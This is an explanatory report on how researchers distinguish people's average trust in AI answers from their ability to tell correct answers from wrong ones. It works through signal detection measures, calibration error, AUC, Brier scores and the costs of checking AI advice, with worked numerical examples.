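# Trusting AI the right amount on average versus telling its correct answers from its wrong ones

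## What is the difference between trusting an AI the right amount and spotting its wrong answers?

Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study whether people trust the output of AI systems as much as it deserves. A person can trust an AI the right amount on average and still be bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If a chatbot gets four in five answers right, a user who expects about four in five to be right has judged its overall accuracy well. But that estimate may not help her much in deciding whether a particular answer is right.

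Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and two users each accept 80 and reject 20. The first user cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones and in effect picks at random, so she accepts about 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. The second accepts 76 correct answers and only 4 wrong ones. Both correctly think that the AI is right about 80% of the time, but the first accepts about four times as many wrong answers. She also rejects about 16 correct answers, while he rejects 4.

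A user's *trust* in an answer is how likely they think it is to be correct. Their *average trust* is the mean of that belief over many answers, and we can compare it with the AI's accuracy on the same answers. *Discrimination*, in the psychological sense, is the ability to give more trust to correct answers than to incorrect ones. The first user trusts every answer at 80%. The second might trust the answers he accepts at 95% and the ones he rejects at 20%. Both figures would match the AI's accuracy, because 76 of the 80 answers he accepts are correct, as are 4 of the 20 he rejects. His average trust over the 100 answers is also 80%, but he discriminates much better than the first user, who trusts correct and incorrect answers equally.

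The *base rate of errors* is the share of wrong answers among those a user sees, here 20%. It depends on the questions as well as the AI, so it changes when a user asks the same chatbot harder questions.

*Reliance* is what the user does with an answer, such as accepting, rejecting or checking it. Accepting an incorrect answer is *overreliance*, and rejecting a correct one is *underreliance*. The first user makes each mistake about 16 times, and because these mistakes cancel out in the total, her 80 acceptances look perfect.

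Trust influences whether a user relies on an AI but doesn't determine it, partly because the user could go with their own answer instead. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, point out that designers who use the AI's chance of being right to guide people's reliance tend to ignore the person's own chance of being right. Someone who thinks the AI's answer has a 60% chance of being correct should still take it if her own guess would be right only 40% of the time. Yet experimenters often blur trust and reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that they measure well-matched trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a user follows the AI, which would not distinguish the two users above.

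Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is taking the AI's recommendation when it is correct and not otherwise. They argue that this definition doesn't separate a wrong belief about how often the AI is right from a wrong choice about when to follow it. For example, teams of a human and an AI often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition to such experiments, they find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which seems to show that people follow the AI too much.

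To address this, Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. A person over-relies if that share is higher than it would be for an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. Any loss not due to the share itself comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, and they call this discrimination loss. If both users' initial answers had always differed from the AI's, the whole gap between them would be discrimination loss. Counting accepted errors is still a good way to count mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they came from over-reliance or poor discrimination.

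### Where the distinction comes from

The standard account of trust in machines, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), was published almost two decades before ChatGPT and reviews research on autopilots, ship navigation and process control. It begins with accidents in which people relied too much on automation. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Trust could also be too low, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

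Lee and See define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is exposed to the consequences. According to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), this is now the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Trust in this sense is broader than a belief about whether an answer is correct. In Lee and See's account, such beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. For question answering, the narrower belief is more convenient because researchers can compare it directly with the share of correct answers.

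Lee and See then separate three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a machine can do:

- *Calibration* is the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Trust above the capabilities is overtrust, and trust below them is distrust.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when capability varies widely and trust hardly moves. Lee and See take the idea from work by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman in the late 1990s.
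- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts one mode of an autopilot more than another. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

*Calibration* is the most widely used of the three words, and its meaning has stretched. Ma and colleagues define it much as Lee and See do, but they also call for people to calibrate their trust case by case, which requires discrimination. Forecasters use the word more strictly, to mean that stated probabilities match frequencies. In this sense, a user's trust is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers they give 70% trust are correct.

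Discrimination between answers is close to Lee and See's resolution, but it requires more than they had in mind. One might describe it as resolution with the specificity narrowed to a single answer. Lee and See wrote about machines whose capability varies with mode and circumstance, where an operator can learn over some weeks that one mode is unreliable. A chatbot may give a particular wrong answer only once, and the user has to catch it then.

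Forecasters had made much the same distinction long before. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced a score for probability forecasts, and in the following decades researchers split it into components. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits Sanders (1963) with apparently the first such decomposition and Murphy (1973) with the one that psychologists came to use most. The components include calibration and, separately, the ability to tell when an event will happen from when it won't. Yates also names a weaker property, "calibration-in-the-large", which requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency. Average trust that equals an AI's accuracy meets only this weaker requirement.

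If it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Meteorologists call this a "no skill" forecast. Yates thinks that is a little unfair, since choosing the right constant takes some knowledge, and a banker's constant forecast of loan defaults would be much more accurate than a layperson's. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, repeat an example from Liberman and Tversky of a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn will be a boy at 50%. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, apply the point to an AI's confidence in its own answers. A model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and zero discrimination.

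A forecaster can also be badly calibrated but good at telling outcomes apart. Yates imagines a market analyst whose stocks always rise when he gives them a 20% chance of rising and never rise when he gives them 70%. An investor should hire him anyway and do the reverse of what he suggests. Yates therefore considers resolution the more fundamental skill, and calibration a matter of putting the right numbers on one's judgements. Zhu and Ebert add, in a note on checking weather forecasts, that a statistician can in principle always correct poor calibration afterwards, but that this correction won't improve resolution. Similarly, if a user trusts an AI too little overall but trusts its wrong answers least, telling her the AI's real accuracy might be enough to correct her trust. The same information wouldn't help a user who trusts every answer equally to tell which answers are wrong.

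That argument assumes that someone has seen enough of the record to interpret it. The investor has to know that this analyst reliably predicts the opposite of what happens. A user with a single medical answer acts on whatever trust she has, and if her trust is 30 points too high on every answer, she may skip a check that she needed. Average trust therefore matters in its own right, but the forecasters' work shows that it is not a substitute for discrimination.

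Some evidence suggests that the two are separate abilities in people as well as separate terms in a formula. Stone and Opel trained participants in judging art history. Feedback on the accuracy of their judgements reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination. Instruction about the art improved discrimination but increased overconfidence. These participants were judging their own answers, which is not quite the same as judging a machine's, but the result makes it risky to assume that improving one ability will improve the other.

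### What an average can hide

An average can hide differences between topics, as well as the differences between answers shown by the two users at the start. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers are about geography and 48 of those are correct, while the other 50 are about tax law and 32 of those are correct. The total is again 80 correct answers. A user who trusts every answer at 80% trusts the AI the right amount on average, but she trusts the geography answers too little (96% are correct) and the tax law answers too much (64% are correct).

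If she learns the two rates and adjusts her trust, she gets somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones over the whole set, because most of the wrong answers are about tax and she now trusts answers about tax less. This doesn't help on a day when she asks only about tax, because she knows that 36% of the answers are wrong but not which ones. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has functional specificity, but only at the level of topics.

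People seem to vary their trust by subject and situation. The qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) found that users who met false answers did not come to mistrust the system in general. Their trust depended on factors such as their own knowledge of the field, the risk they perceived and the stakes of the decision. Because the study interpreted users' experiences, it cannot show whether they trusted the system more where it was more accurate.

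Averaging across users can also hide misplaced trust. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and half of a group trusts it completely while the other half trusts it at 60%. An experimenter who compares the group's mean trust with the AI's accuracy will report an excellent match, even though everyone in the group trusts the AI either too much or too little. People also differ in discrimination. Lee and See cite several studies of automation in which some people's trust changed substantially with the machine's capability and other people's changed relatively little.

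Researchers can easily miss these differences when they measure trust by questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way. The most popular questionnaire has 12 items about the system as a whole, such as whether it is dependable. The resulting score may fairly summarize a person's attitude, but it cannot show whether she trusts the system's correct answers more than its incorrect ones.

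### Why chatbots make the problem acute

Automation could fail without its users noticing long before chatbots, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*. But an autopilot has a limited set of functions, and its operators can learn where each is weak. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about contract law, cooking and computer code in the same fluent prose, so users get few of the cues that a different mode or instrument would give.

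Wrong answers can also be hard to recognize. Ryser and colleagues define hallucinations as outputs that are factually incorrect but appear plausible, and Yona and colleagues add that such errors are often stated in an authoritative tone. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 90% of the time, whose errors look identical to its correct answers unless its confidence tracks its correctness. A person who reads many good answers from such a model learns how accurate it is on average, but not what a wrong answer looks like. Yona and colleagues also expect checking to get harder as models improve, because more sophisticated output is harder for users to verify.

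Then there is the matter of what people ask. They often go to a chatbot because they don't know the answer, which leaves them badly placed to judge the reply. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests this as the reason why participants who saw only the AI's solution so often believed wrong ones: they knew too little about the field to tell the difference. Confidence in one's own knowledge may be a poor guide as well. When Yates had 38 people forecast 20 college basketball games, their ratings of how well they knew the teams had practically no correlation with how good their forecasts were. (They were amateurs, and he left open whether professionals would do better.)

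Yates also remarked that, for factual questions, it is hard to imagine how anyone could separate all of their right answers from their wrong ones without already knowing the answers. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user who could discriminate perfectly would seldom need to ask. Partial discrimination is easier. A programmer can run the code, a student can open the book that the chatbot cites, and someone with a rough idea of a country's population will notice a figure that is ten times too large. A traveller who wants a sentence in a language she doesn't speak can't make any such check. She may know that such translations are right 19 times in 20 and still have no reason to trust this one more or less than any other.

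## How are average trust and discrimination measured?

To measure either ability, a researcher needs a set of answers that she already knows to be right or wrong, and a record of how a user treated each one. The simplest record is a list of acceptances and rejections. Take again an AI that gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and a user called B who accepts 80 and rejects 20. He does better than chance but still makes mistakes of both kinds:

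| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |

B's *correct-acceptance rate* is the share of correct answers that he accepts, 72/80 = 0.9. His *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that he accepts, 8/20 = 0.4. The second column adds no information, because B rejects every answer he doesn't accept. He therefore underrelies on 10% of the correct answers and overrelies on 40% of the wrong ones. *False trust* is the share of his accepted answers that are wrong, 8/80 = 10%. It matters a great deal to B, but it depends on the AI's error rate as well as his judgement.

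Someone who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate, so a gap between the two rates is a sign of discrimination. Psychologists usually convert the rates before subtracting one from the other. The conversion comes from signal detection theory, a framework for judgements based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded or whether a face is familiar.

When applied to AI answers, signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how trustworthy it is. Correct answers seem more trustworthy on average, but some wrong answers look good and some correct ones look odd. The user sets a minimum level of trustworthiness, called the criterion, and accepts every answer that seems to exceed it. Her discrimination is the distance between the average impression she gets from correct answers and the average she gets from wrong ones.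 Her readiness to accept answers depends on where she sets the criterion.

Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but if they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each group, with the same spread in both, the two acceptance rates are enough to calculate the distance and the criterion. The calculation uses the function *z*, which converts each rate into a position on a standard normal curve. For a proportion *p*, z(*p*) is the point where a proportion *p* of the area under the curve lies to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.98) is about 2 and z(0.16) is about −1.

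B accepts 90% of the correct answers, so their average impression lies z(0.9) = 1.28 standard deviations above his criterion. He accepts 40% of the wrong ones, and z(0.4) = −0.25, so their average lies a quarter of a standard deviation below it. The distance between the two averages is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(correct-acceptance rate) − z(false-acceptance rate) = 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.53

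A d′ of zero means no discrimination. The response bias, *c*, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(correct-acceptance rate) + z(false-acceptance rate)] = −½ × (1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.51

A negative *c* indicates a tendency to accept, and a positive *c* a tendency to reject. Some researchers report a different index of bias, β. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) calculates it as *e* raised to the power c × d′. A β below 1 indicates a tendency to accept, and B's is about 0.45.

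Users who accept the same number of answers can have different values of *c*, as the two users at the start of this report did when they each accepted 80. The one who picked at random accepted 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0 and a *c* of −0.84. The other accepted 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a *c* of −0.40. He reached the same total with a weaker bias towards acceptance because most of the answers were correct and he recognized them. The best value of *c* depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, so it is not necessarily zero.

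### Measures for stated probabilities

Acceptances don't measure how much the user trusted each answer. B might have accepted an answer after judging it 95% likely to be correct, or only 55%. Researchers can instead ask the user how likely each answer is to be correct, and then compare the user's average trust directly with the AI's accuracy.

Suppose three users rate the same 100 answers. A gives every answer 0.8. B gives 0.9 to the 80 answers he accepted above, 72 of which are correct, and 0.4 to the other 20, 8 of which are correct. C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B but trusts them all less, giving 0.7 to the first group and 0.2 to the second.

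*Mean bias* is average trust minus the AI's accuracy, which is 0.8 here. A and B both have an average trust of 0.8, so their mean bias is zero. C's average trust is 0.6, so her mean bias is −0.2, meaning she undertrusts the AI by 20 percentage points.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is a stricter test. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar ratings, finds the gap between average trust and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

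ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |tₖ − aₖ|

Here *n* is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in group *k*, tₖ is the average trust in that group, and aₖ is the share of its answers that are correct. A and B have an ECE of zero. The answers B rates 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, and those he rates 0.4 are correct 40% of the time. C's trust is 0.2 too low in both groups, so her ECE is 0.2. If B rounded his ratings to 1 and 0, his average trust would still be 0.8 and his mean bias zero, but his ECE would rise to 0.16 because he would be certain but wrong about 16 answers.

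Neither measure separates A from B. That requires a measure of ranking, such as the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one gives 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher trust, with each tie counting as half. A rates all answers alike, so all her pairs are ties and her AUC is 0.5, which is chance. B gives the correct answer more trust in 72 × 12 = 864 pairs and ties in another 672, so his AUC is (864 + 336)/1,600 = 0.75. C has the same AUC, because subtracting 0.2 from every rating doesn't change the order.

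The *Brier score* combines both abilities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the user's trust and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A's score is 0.16, B's is 0.12 and C's is 0.16. The decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why A and C tie:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

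= Σ (nₖ/n) × (tₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n) × (aₖ − a)² + a × (1 − a)

where *a* is the AI's overall accuracy. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for poor calibration, and zero is the best value. Resolution is a reward for sorting the answers into groups whose accuracy differs from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the AI's accuracy and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three users. The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same rating.

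| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 0.8 for all 100 | 0.9 for 80, 0.4 for 20 | 0.7 for 80, 0.2 for 20 |
| Mean bias | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

C's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones improves her Brier score by 0.04, but undertrusting all the answers worsens it by the same amount. She therefore gets the same score as A, who is perfectly calibrated but can't discriminate at all. A researcher who saw only the Brier scores would think A and C equally good, even though C discriminates as well as B. Adding 0.2 to each of C's ratings would make them match B's, but adding a constant to A's ratings wouldn't improve them.

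### Why common measures mix the two up

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments presented as measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice. Eight reported the *agreement fraction*, which is how often users agree with the AI, and eight reported the *switch fraction*, which is how often users change their minds after seeing its advice. As Raees and Papangelis point out, neither measure depends on whether the advice was correct.

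Thirteen of the experiments reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Measuring only overreliance is misleading because anyone can reduce it by rejecting more answers. Suppose B becomes stricter while his discrimination stays the same. If his false-acceptance rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the signal detection model implies that his correct-acceptance rate falls from 0.9 to about 0.76. He now accepts 4 wrong answers instead of 8, but he also rejects about 20 correct answers instead of 8. A researcher who counted only accepted errors would find that overreliance had halved, and might wrongly conclude that B had become better at detecting mistakes.

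The same error has a long history in memory research. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a test in which a person sees 25 faces and later says which faces she recognizes. If the test includes only those 25 faces, someone who remembers nothing but always answers "yes" gets a perfect score, so the test also needs new faces. For the same reason, an experiment on AI errors needs correct AI answers as well as wrong ones, and the experimenter has to report how users responded to both.

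Even then, the percentage of right decisions can mislead. Wixted compares one person who recognizes 84% of old faces and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of new ones with another whose rates are 98% and 50%. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory. But the formula for d′ gives about 2 for both. The second person just says "yes" more readily. (This relies on the equal-spread assumption, but Wixted argues that percent correct rests on a theory too, and that researchers who use it are usually unaware of that.)

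Questionnaires about a system as a whole can't measure discrimination. They also measure average trust only crudely, because a researcher can't convert a score of 5 out of 7 into a percentage to compare with the system's accuracy. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments included some subjective measure, such as trust in the system or confidence in a decision.

### Oversight as error detection

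The same framework applies to people whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes. Laws and ethical guidelines call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that such oversight depends on reliable error detection, and that signal detection theory can help explain why detection succeeds or fails. They distinguish an overseer's *sensitivity*, how well she detects errors, from her *response bias*, her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either one.

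The distinction affects how to improve poor oversight. If two overseers let the same number of errors through, one may be unable to recognize them while the other recognizes many but hesitates to report them. Training in the subject might help the first but would do little for the second, who might need a lower threshold for speaking up.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors. An overseer of a hiring system, for example, might need to notice that it treats similar applicants differently. People disagree about what counts as unfair, and the two-by-two table can't be filled in for unfairness until that is decided, so the method includes choosing a fairness standard. Their proposal is conceptual and offers a way to describe overseers, but no evidence about how good they are.

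An overseer looks for errors, so it is natural to treat a wrong answer as the signal, which reverses the table. B now reports 12 of the 20 wrong answers as errors (0.6) and 8 of the 80 correct ones (0.1). His d′ is still 1.53, but his *c* changes from −0.51 to +0.51, because a tendency to accept answers is a tendency not to report errors. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing which convention each one uses.

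Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, credit Langer and his co-authors with the idea but treat correct advice as the signal, as this report does. They use d′ and *c* to separate two reasons people might do badly with AI advice, taking too little of it and taking it in the wrong cases. Two of the ten datasets they reanalysed illustrate the difference. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have done much better just by accepting more advice. In the other, people and the AI both judged the sentiment of book reviews well (88% and 84% correct), and people's bias was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination offered a large gain.

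### When users have their own answer first

Users can accept an AI's answer without being influenced by it. For example, a doctor who independently reaches the same diagnosis as an AI counts as accepting its answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues consider this the main flaw in ordinary acceptance rates. To correct for it, they ask for the user's answer before and after the advice, and count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's. They first proposed this method in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022).

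They then compute two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was correct. It is the share of these in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers cases where the user was correct at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the user kept her own answer.

RAIR is a correct-acceptance rate for disagreements, and 1 minus RSR is the corresponding false-acceptance rate. A perfect user would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. The two should be reported together, as Schemmer and colleagues insist, because a user who never switches to the AI's answer has a perfect RSR but a RAIR of zero.

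Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easy it is to misread RAIR or RSR alone. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice and rely on themselves. But these participants mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right. They switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases when it was correct and in 28.1% of cases when it was wrong. Using the formulas above, these rates give a d′ of about 0.04 and a *c* of about 0.56.

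A second group also saw which words had most influenced the AI. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, and their RSR was about the same, at 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have accepted more advice, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. The formulas partly support this argument, since they give a d′ of about 0.23, which is higher but still low. Both values of d′ are rough because they are calculated from group averages, and the increase in RAIR was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire with items such as "I think I can trust the AI." The average score was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire scores didn't reflect any change in behaviour.

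Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's has become standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. Guo and colleagues defend this because an experimenter who knows what the person would have said alone can compare the result with the best possible combination of the person's judgement and the AI's. But people who have just committed to an answer may be more reluctant to accept the AI's than people who ask a chatbot before forming a view. The method also excludes cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred from these cases, but a user who shares the AI's mistake still ends up with a wrong answer. RAIR and RSR work best for yes-or-no questions, where either the user or the AI must be right whenever they disagree. On an open question, both can be wrong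 in different ways, and such cases count towards neither measure. If the user has no initial answer, only the ordinary acceptance rates are available.

### What can distort the measures

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out. Berger and colleagues make this assumption, as does *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) in its model of people working with automated classifiers. But the assumption may well fail for chatbots. Some wrong answers are absurd and others are plausible, so impressions of them might vary more than impressions of correct answers.

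Suppose the average correct answer makes an impression one unit stronger than the average wrong one, and the standard deviation of these impressions is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. A lenient user who sets her criterion one unit below the average wrong answer accepts 98% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.33. If a warning makes her raise the criterion by two units, she accepts 50% and 25%, and d′ falls to 0.67. Her measured discrimination has halved, although she perceives the answers the same way.

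Probability ratings reduce this problem because the AUC doesn't assume any particular distribution, but the AUC depends on how finely people rate. B's AUC is 0.75, while a smooth equal-spread model with his d′ of 1.53 would have an AUC of about 0.86. The model assumes that B's impressions also differ within his two groups of answers, in ways that his two ratings don't reveal. His data can't show whether they do.

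Small numbers of answers cause larger errors. Suppose a person with B's abilities judges only ten answers, two of them wrong. She has a 36% chance of accepting neither wrong answer, a 48% chance of accepting one and a 16% chance of accepting both. If she accepts neither or both, her false-acceptance rate is 0 or 1, and *z* of either is infinite, so researchers adjust the rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. If she accepts seven of the eight correct answers, this adjustment gives her a d′ of 1.93, 0.97 or 0, depending on whether she accepts neither, one or both of the wrong answers.

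The adjustment can also produce a positive d′ when there is no discrimination. If A, who trusts every answer at 0.8, accepts all 100, her adjusted rates are 80.5/81 and 20.5/21, which give a d′ of about 0.5. The rates differ only because there are more correct answers than wrong ones. An experimenter can avoid this by using equal numbers of each, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but then the AI is wrong half the time, far more often than most AIs people would choose to use.

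ECE can also overstate miscalibration when groups are small. If a perfectly calibrated user rates two answers at 0.8 each, the share that are correct can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it never matches the rating. The average gap for such pairs is about 0.26, so a researcher who sorted many answers into pairs would wrongly conclude that the user was badly calibrated. Larger groups can hide miscalibration. Suppose a user gives 0.9 to answers that are correct 70% of the time and 0.7 to an equal number that are correct 90% of the time. If both ratings fall in the same group, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero, even though she trusts the less accurate answers more.

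Pooling data from several users can hide poor calibration in the same way, and it tends to understate d′ when users have different biases. Suppose one user accepts 98% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while another accepts 50% and 2%. Each has a d′ of about 2, but their combined rates of 74% and 26% give a d′ of only about 1.3. So it is better to calculate d′ for each user and then average, provided each user has judged enough answers.

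Pooling answers from different topics can instead make discrimination look better than it is. In the earlier example of geography and tax law, a user who has learned the AI's accuracy on each topic gives every geography answer 0.96 and every tax answer 0.64. Over all 100 answers her AUC is 0.75, the same as B's, but within either topic it is 0.5, the same as A's.

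## What is discrimination worth to a user?

A, who trusts every answer at 0.8, makes 80 correct judgements out of 100 if she accepts them all, because the AI gets 80% right. If she accepted only 80% of the answers to match the AI's accuracy, she would have to reject 20 at random, since she can't tell which ones are wrong. She would then accept about 64 of the 80 correct answers and reject about 4 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 68 correct judgements. An answer she rejects at random is four times as likely to be correct as wrong, so on average each rejection does more harm than good.

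Accepting 80 answers is compatible with very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the range of possible results is widest when people follow an AI exactly as often as it is right. Here the range runs from 60 correct judgements, if all 20 rejected answers are correct, to 100, if all 20 are wrong. B makes 84, because he accepts 72 correct answers and rejects 12 wrong ones. Rejecting answers pays for him only because more than half of the ones he rejects are wrong. (These totals count rejecting a wrong answer as a success. That is fair for a yes-or-no question, where rejecting one answer means giving the other, but on an open question the user still needs an answer.)

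Psychologists call A's mistaken rule *probability matching*. If one button pays out on 70% of trials and another on 30%, a player who always presses the first wins 70% of the time, while a player who presses each in proportion to its payouts wins only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) found strong evidence that people match probabilities even with real money at stake, although *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that this is people's default. Someone who overrides an AI usually has a reason, so she isn't matching on purpose, but if her reasons are poor, she gets much the same result.

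*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In the study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The cars were chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants followed the advice in 69.5% of cases, close to its accuracy, but only 62% to 67% of their decisions were correct, depending on how the interface presented the advice. They would have been correct 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice, and about 60% of the time if they had followed a random 69.5% of it. Participants therefore had some discrimination, but not enough to make overriding worthwhile, since about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct.

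Researchers disagree about whether accepting everything can count as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis think it can't, because a user who accepts every answer from an accurate system is merely complying, however well she scores. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, would judge the user's strategy instead of its outcome. They would call her reliance appropriate if she defers to the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. By that standard, A is right to accept everything if she would get fewer than 80 answers right herself. This seems the fairer standard, because she can only act on the information she has. Still, her 80 correct judgements are no evidence that she would notice a wrong answer.

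### When users can check answers

So far, both kinds of mistake have counted equally, and the user could only accept or reject an answer. Often she can also check it. Suppose that checking means a loss of 1 unit but finds any error and lets her correct it, while accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 5. Accepting an answer with a chance *e* of being wrong then means an average loss of 5*e*, so she should check whenever *e* is more than 1/5 = 0.2.

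A thinks every answer has exactly a 0.2 chance of being wrong, so she is indifferent between checking everything and checking nothing. B trusts 80 answers at 0.9 and accepts them, which lets through 8 errors. He trusts the other 20 at 0.4 and checks them. C sorts the answers as B does but trusts the two groups at 0.7 and 0.2. She checks everything because she thinks even the better group has a 0.3 chance of error.

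| | Answers checked | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if she accepts everything | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| A, if she checks everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |

B's discrimination saves him 40 units. Someone with perfect discrimination would check only the 20 wrong answers and lose 20 units, so B gets half of the possible saving. C discriminates just as well as B but saves nothing, because her general undertrust puts both groups on the same side of the threshold. Overtrust can have the same effect. A user who sorted the answers the same way but trusted the groups at 0.95 and 0.85 would accept everything and also lose 100 units.

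The level of trust doesn't have to be exactly right, however. If C undertrusted every answer by 5 points instead of 20, she would trust the better group at 0.85, accept it and pay 60. When she undertrusts by 20 points, she checks everything, so she could discover her mistake by noticing that 90% of the answers she had trusted at 0.7 were correct. The user who overtrusts and accepts everything learns of an error only if it causes trouble later.

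Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove a more general version of this result. They study automated systems that score an AI's answers cheaply and can call for an expensive check, such as inspection by a person. If the scores are calibrated, the best policy has two thresholds: reject answers with low scores, accept those with high scores and check those in between. The expected cost of an answer is then the cost of the cheapest option at its score. Without the option to reject, and with the costs used here, that is

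cost per answer = the smaller of 1 and 5 × (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the user's trust. For A this is 1 for every answer. For B it is 0.5 for 80 answers and 1 for 20, which again gives 60. As with the forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day, calibration isn't enough. The scores also need *sharpness*, meaning that they often lie near 0 or 1. The formula doesn't work for C, because her trust is not calibrated and she misjudges what each option will cost her.

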